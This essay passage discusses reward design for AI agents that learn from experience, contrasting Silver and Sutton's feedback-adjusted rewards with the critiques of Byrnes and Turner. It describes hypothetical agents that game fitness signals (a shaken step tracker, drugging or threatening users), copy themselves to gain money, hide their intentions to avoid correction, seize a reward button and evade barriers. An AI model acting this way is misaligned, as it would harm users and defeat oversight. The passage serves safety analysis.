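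Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals beneath it. A little human feedback can then direct a lot of learning, because the agent learns from the signals between one user report and the next. Vamplew and colleagues' vector rewards would also keep the signals separate, but people would choose the trade-off between them, whereas in Silver and Sutton's proposal a network does.

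They give the same answer to the paperclip maximiser, arguing that signs of human concern would change the reward function before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when they see someone gaming the system, but add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". On a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, Silver similarly imagined a system whose overall goal is human well-being, and which changes its mix of signals as soon as its paperclips cause distress. He said he wasn't claiming to have the answers.

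The plan aims to correct a wrong reward, which is more realistic than hoping to write the right one at the start. Users also report on results, so the rater's first impression isn't final. But heart rate, sleep and steps are mostly means to fitness, and Sutton and Barto warned in their 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals may achieve them without achieving the real goal. The plan therefore relies heavily on the feedback to catch such errors.

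Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make agents harder to understand. They hope that the time real experiments take will slow any runaway improvement.

### Byrnes's answer

Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that their plan for steering it would fail and produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die.

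He first objects that the agent can game the signals. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise by threatening to kill them. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish might make copies of itself to acquire money around the world, in case the money helped it hire tutors or bribe the examiners.

Adjusting the weights doesn't necessarily help. If the paint shaker records 100,000 steps, a day with 8 hours of sleep earns 18 under the corrected weights, against 8.8 for an honest day. If the network cuts the points for steps by another factor of ten, the day with the shaker still earns more, 9 against 8.08, and the same is true for any step weight above zero. Byrnes imagines a network that can choose among rewards by setting 100 such weights, and he calls the set of choices a "100-dimensional snake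 pit", since a flexible way of choosing doesn't help if every option is dangerous.

Silver and Sutton's network might do better than this, because it takes the agent's interactions as input and could learn to recognise a paint shaker. The user could also complain, but those complaints would then help determine the reward, and a capable agent could raise its reward by threatening the user into reporting satisfaction. Similarly, the agent could reduce the distress signals Silver proposes using by changing the people who give them.

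Byrnes next objects that the agent's learned values will differ from its reward anyway, as they do in a person who refuses an addictive drug. The difference could make the plan work only if the errors in the values happened to cancel the errors in the reward, which he thinks unlikely.

Byrnes expects critics to point out that reinforcement learning works well today despite these problems. He agrees, but says it works because developers can watch an agent, switch it off when it misbehaves, change the reward and start again. They can use this method to fix a racing boat that circles to collect bonus points. It stops working once an agent can anticipate correction and plan around it. Such an agent would hide its intentions until it could act without being stopped. Developers might first see failed attempts at deception, but Byrnes thinks they would train those away and believe they had solved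 the problem.

The last argument is the strongest of the three because it applies to almost any aim, reward or not, that differs from what the developers want. It assumes that the agent plans over long periods and knows a good deal about its developers. Giving the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, would weaken its motive to resist, but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want most.

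Byrnes is less worried about today's language models. He takes their friendliness as some evidence of a decent character, because pretraining makes them continue text as people would. An agent that learned only from experience would not acquire a decent character this way, and it would treat human kindness only as a fact about how people behave. If he is right, a company that leaves out human data loses something that makes its current products safer.

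### Replies from Sutton and from readers

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X by the next day, and Byrnes answered him. In his public talks, Sutton has mostly questioned the motives and mood of people who worry about AI. In June 2025, at the National University of Singapore, he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", which he thinks would damage cooperation, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he blamed the fear partly on politics and proposed "decentralized cooperation" instead.

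Sutton has also asked why people feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton themselves reason about future AIs from the algorithms they expect, and that one can reason about those AIs' motives in the same way. That seems right. Sutton's point about control is a reasonable concern about who would govern AI, but it doesn't help a programmer decide what to put in the reward function.

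One of Byrnes's readers thought human feedback would deal with his examples, because an agent whose values are still forming is too weak to force anyone to do anything, and any attempt would bring negative feedback. The reader expected the agent to learn some strange substitute for reward that fails in new situations. Byrnes replied that a good learner revises its early lessons. A chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, and later learns when to sacrifice it. Since these agents never stop learning, he thinks most mistaken values will correct themselves, except those that lead to irreversible acts or to avoiding a situation altogether. The reader thought an agent would start protecting its values once they were coherent enough. Nobody has run the kind of training that would show which of them is right.

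Another reader argued that bad rewards also limit an agent's abilities. If an agent earns reward for research papers that merely look good, it won't become a superhuman researcher, so developers will have to solve the problem to get the abilities they want. Byrnes replied that developers could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, then press a reward button themselves only after a waiting period and careful checks. This could work well until the agent is able to take control of the button. He added that it wouldn't work for alignment research, because people often accept bad arguments there. His claim makes an exception to Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging is easier than doing. The reader didn't accept the exception, believing that checking solutions is much easier than finding them. Both agreed that the arrangement could become dangerous if the button's security failed.

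A third commenter suggested that a defender of Silver might say that alignment is a normal engineering problem and that developers will have time to experiment before any AI can do irreparable damage. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. The defender's argument holds only if early failures are visible and have the same causes as later, more serious ones. Byrnes's account of deception is a reason to doubt both conditions.

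### Rewards for thoughts, and when to stop learning

Byrnes still sees promise in rewards, but in *Reward Function Design* (2025) he traces much of the danger to rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behavior. Such rewards can punish lying only when the agent is caught, so the agent may learn to avoid getting caught.

Human compassion seems to work differently. Someone who could secretly destroy a planet of distant, happy aliens for a cup of bubble tea would refuse, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns what other people are like when they are present, and keeps applying this when they are absent, without unlearning it. A designer might copy this with a reward based on the agent's thoughts and a rule that blocks some learning updates. But the agent might learn to think in ways that the reward function can't detect.

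Under the rule about updates, the agent's aims fit the reward so closely that they include the reward's errors if it learns too much, but they may be a poor version of what the designer wanted if it learns too little. Byrnes has no general solution to this dilemma.

One reader of the post preferred making agents risk-averse, an idea the reader credits to the philosopher William MacAskill. Developers would pay the AI for its work and train it to have a utility of 1 − e^(−αw) for wealth w. This utility can never exceed 1, so a takeover attempt that has a 50% chance of success and yields nothing if it fails has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If α is 0.35 per dollar, a guaranteed $2 has a utility of 0.503, so the AI should take the $2. The proposal requires little knowledge of the AI's other aims, but it depends on training producing exactly this attitude to risk, even when the stakes are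 far higher than any the AI was trained on.

### Turner's advice

Turner drew a more radical conclusion in 2022. He argued that training won't produce an agent that maximises the stated objective, so researchers should stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise and ask how to develop good dispositions in the agent instead. He still sees some use in asking which policy would score highest, since the answer can suggest ways for things to go wrong, but he thinks researchers should then check whether training could actually lead to them.

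The difference shows up in practice when a reward contains a known error. On the beach, for example, the counter also gives reward for 50 painted shells among 950 pebbles. A designer looking for the right reward will repair the counter, and one who follows Turner will also ask what the agent had learned to care about before it first came across a shell. If the agent starts training on beaches without shells, its interest in pebbles may already be settled when it first gets reward for a shell. Brown and Young's maze agents give this some support, since they kept a preference from their first stage of training.

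This advice is hard to follow because, although a designer can read a reward function, nobody can yet determine a large network's dispositions by inspecting it or predict them from its training schedule. Turner tried to explain how training could produce an AI that cares about real diamonds, but the researcher John Wentworth objected that the explanation didn't show why the AI wouldn't game the specification instead. Richard Ngo, who had earlier come to a similar view, thought Turner had stated it far too strongly and had overestimated how many people were making the mistake he criticized.

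Byrnes accepts much of Turner's picture of how values form but still studies reward functions. For an agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, the reward function is one of the few things a programmer writes. Turner's advice suits language models better, since developers can also shape them through pretraining data and instructions.

### Recommendations that hold on either view

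Several precautions make sense whether or not trained agents want reward, though for different reasons.

| Precaution | If the agent wants reward | If reward only shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward signal secure and out of the agent's reach | It would take control to get more reward | It might take control to stop anyone from changing its aims |
| Keep checking for loopholes during training, and close them | It will use every loophole it can find | Each rewarded cheat strengthens a habit of cheating |
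| Reward results and not the steps towards them | It will repeat the steps and never finish | It may come to value the steps |
| Test the agent where reward and task come apart | It will abandon the task | Its choice will show which aim it picked up |
| Block irreversible actions by means other than reward | A penalty won't stop an action that also removes the penalty | A penalty comes too late to change the aim behind the action |

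The fourth precaution has the limits that Højmark and colleagues ran into, because a model that suspects it is being tested may not show its real preferences. The fifth is the most important for capable agents. Barriers such as locked doors and withheld permissions don't depend on any theory of what the agent wants. Byrnes accepts that they help, but he thinks relying on them is a bad plan when agents keep getting better at evading them.

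Other recommendations depend on which view is right. Inspecting the reward function shows a developer the agent's goal only if the agent pursues reward. Advice on when to stop training can even reverse. More training makes the agent safer if the reward is correct and the agent is still learning to pursue it, but if the reward has a flaw, more training gives the agent more chances to discover it.
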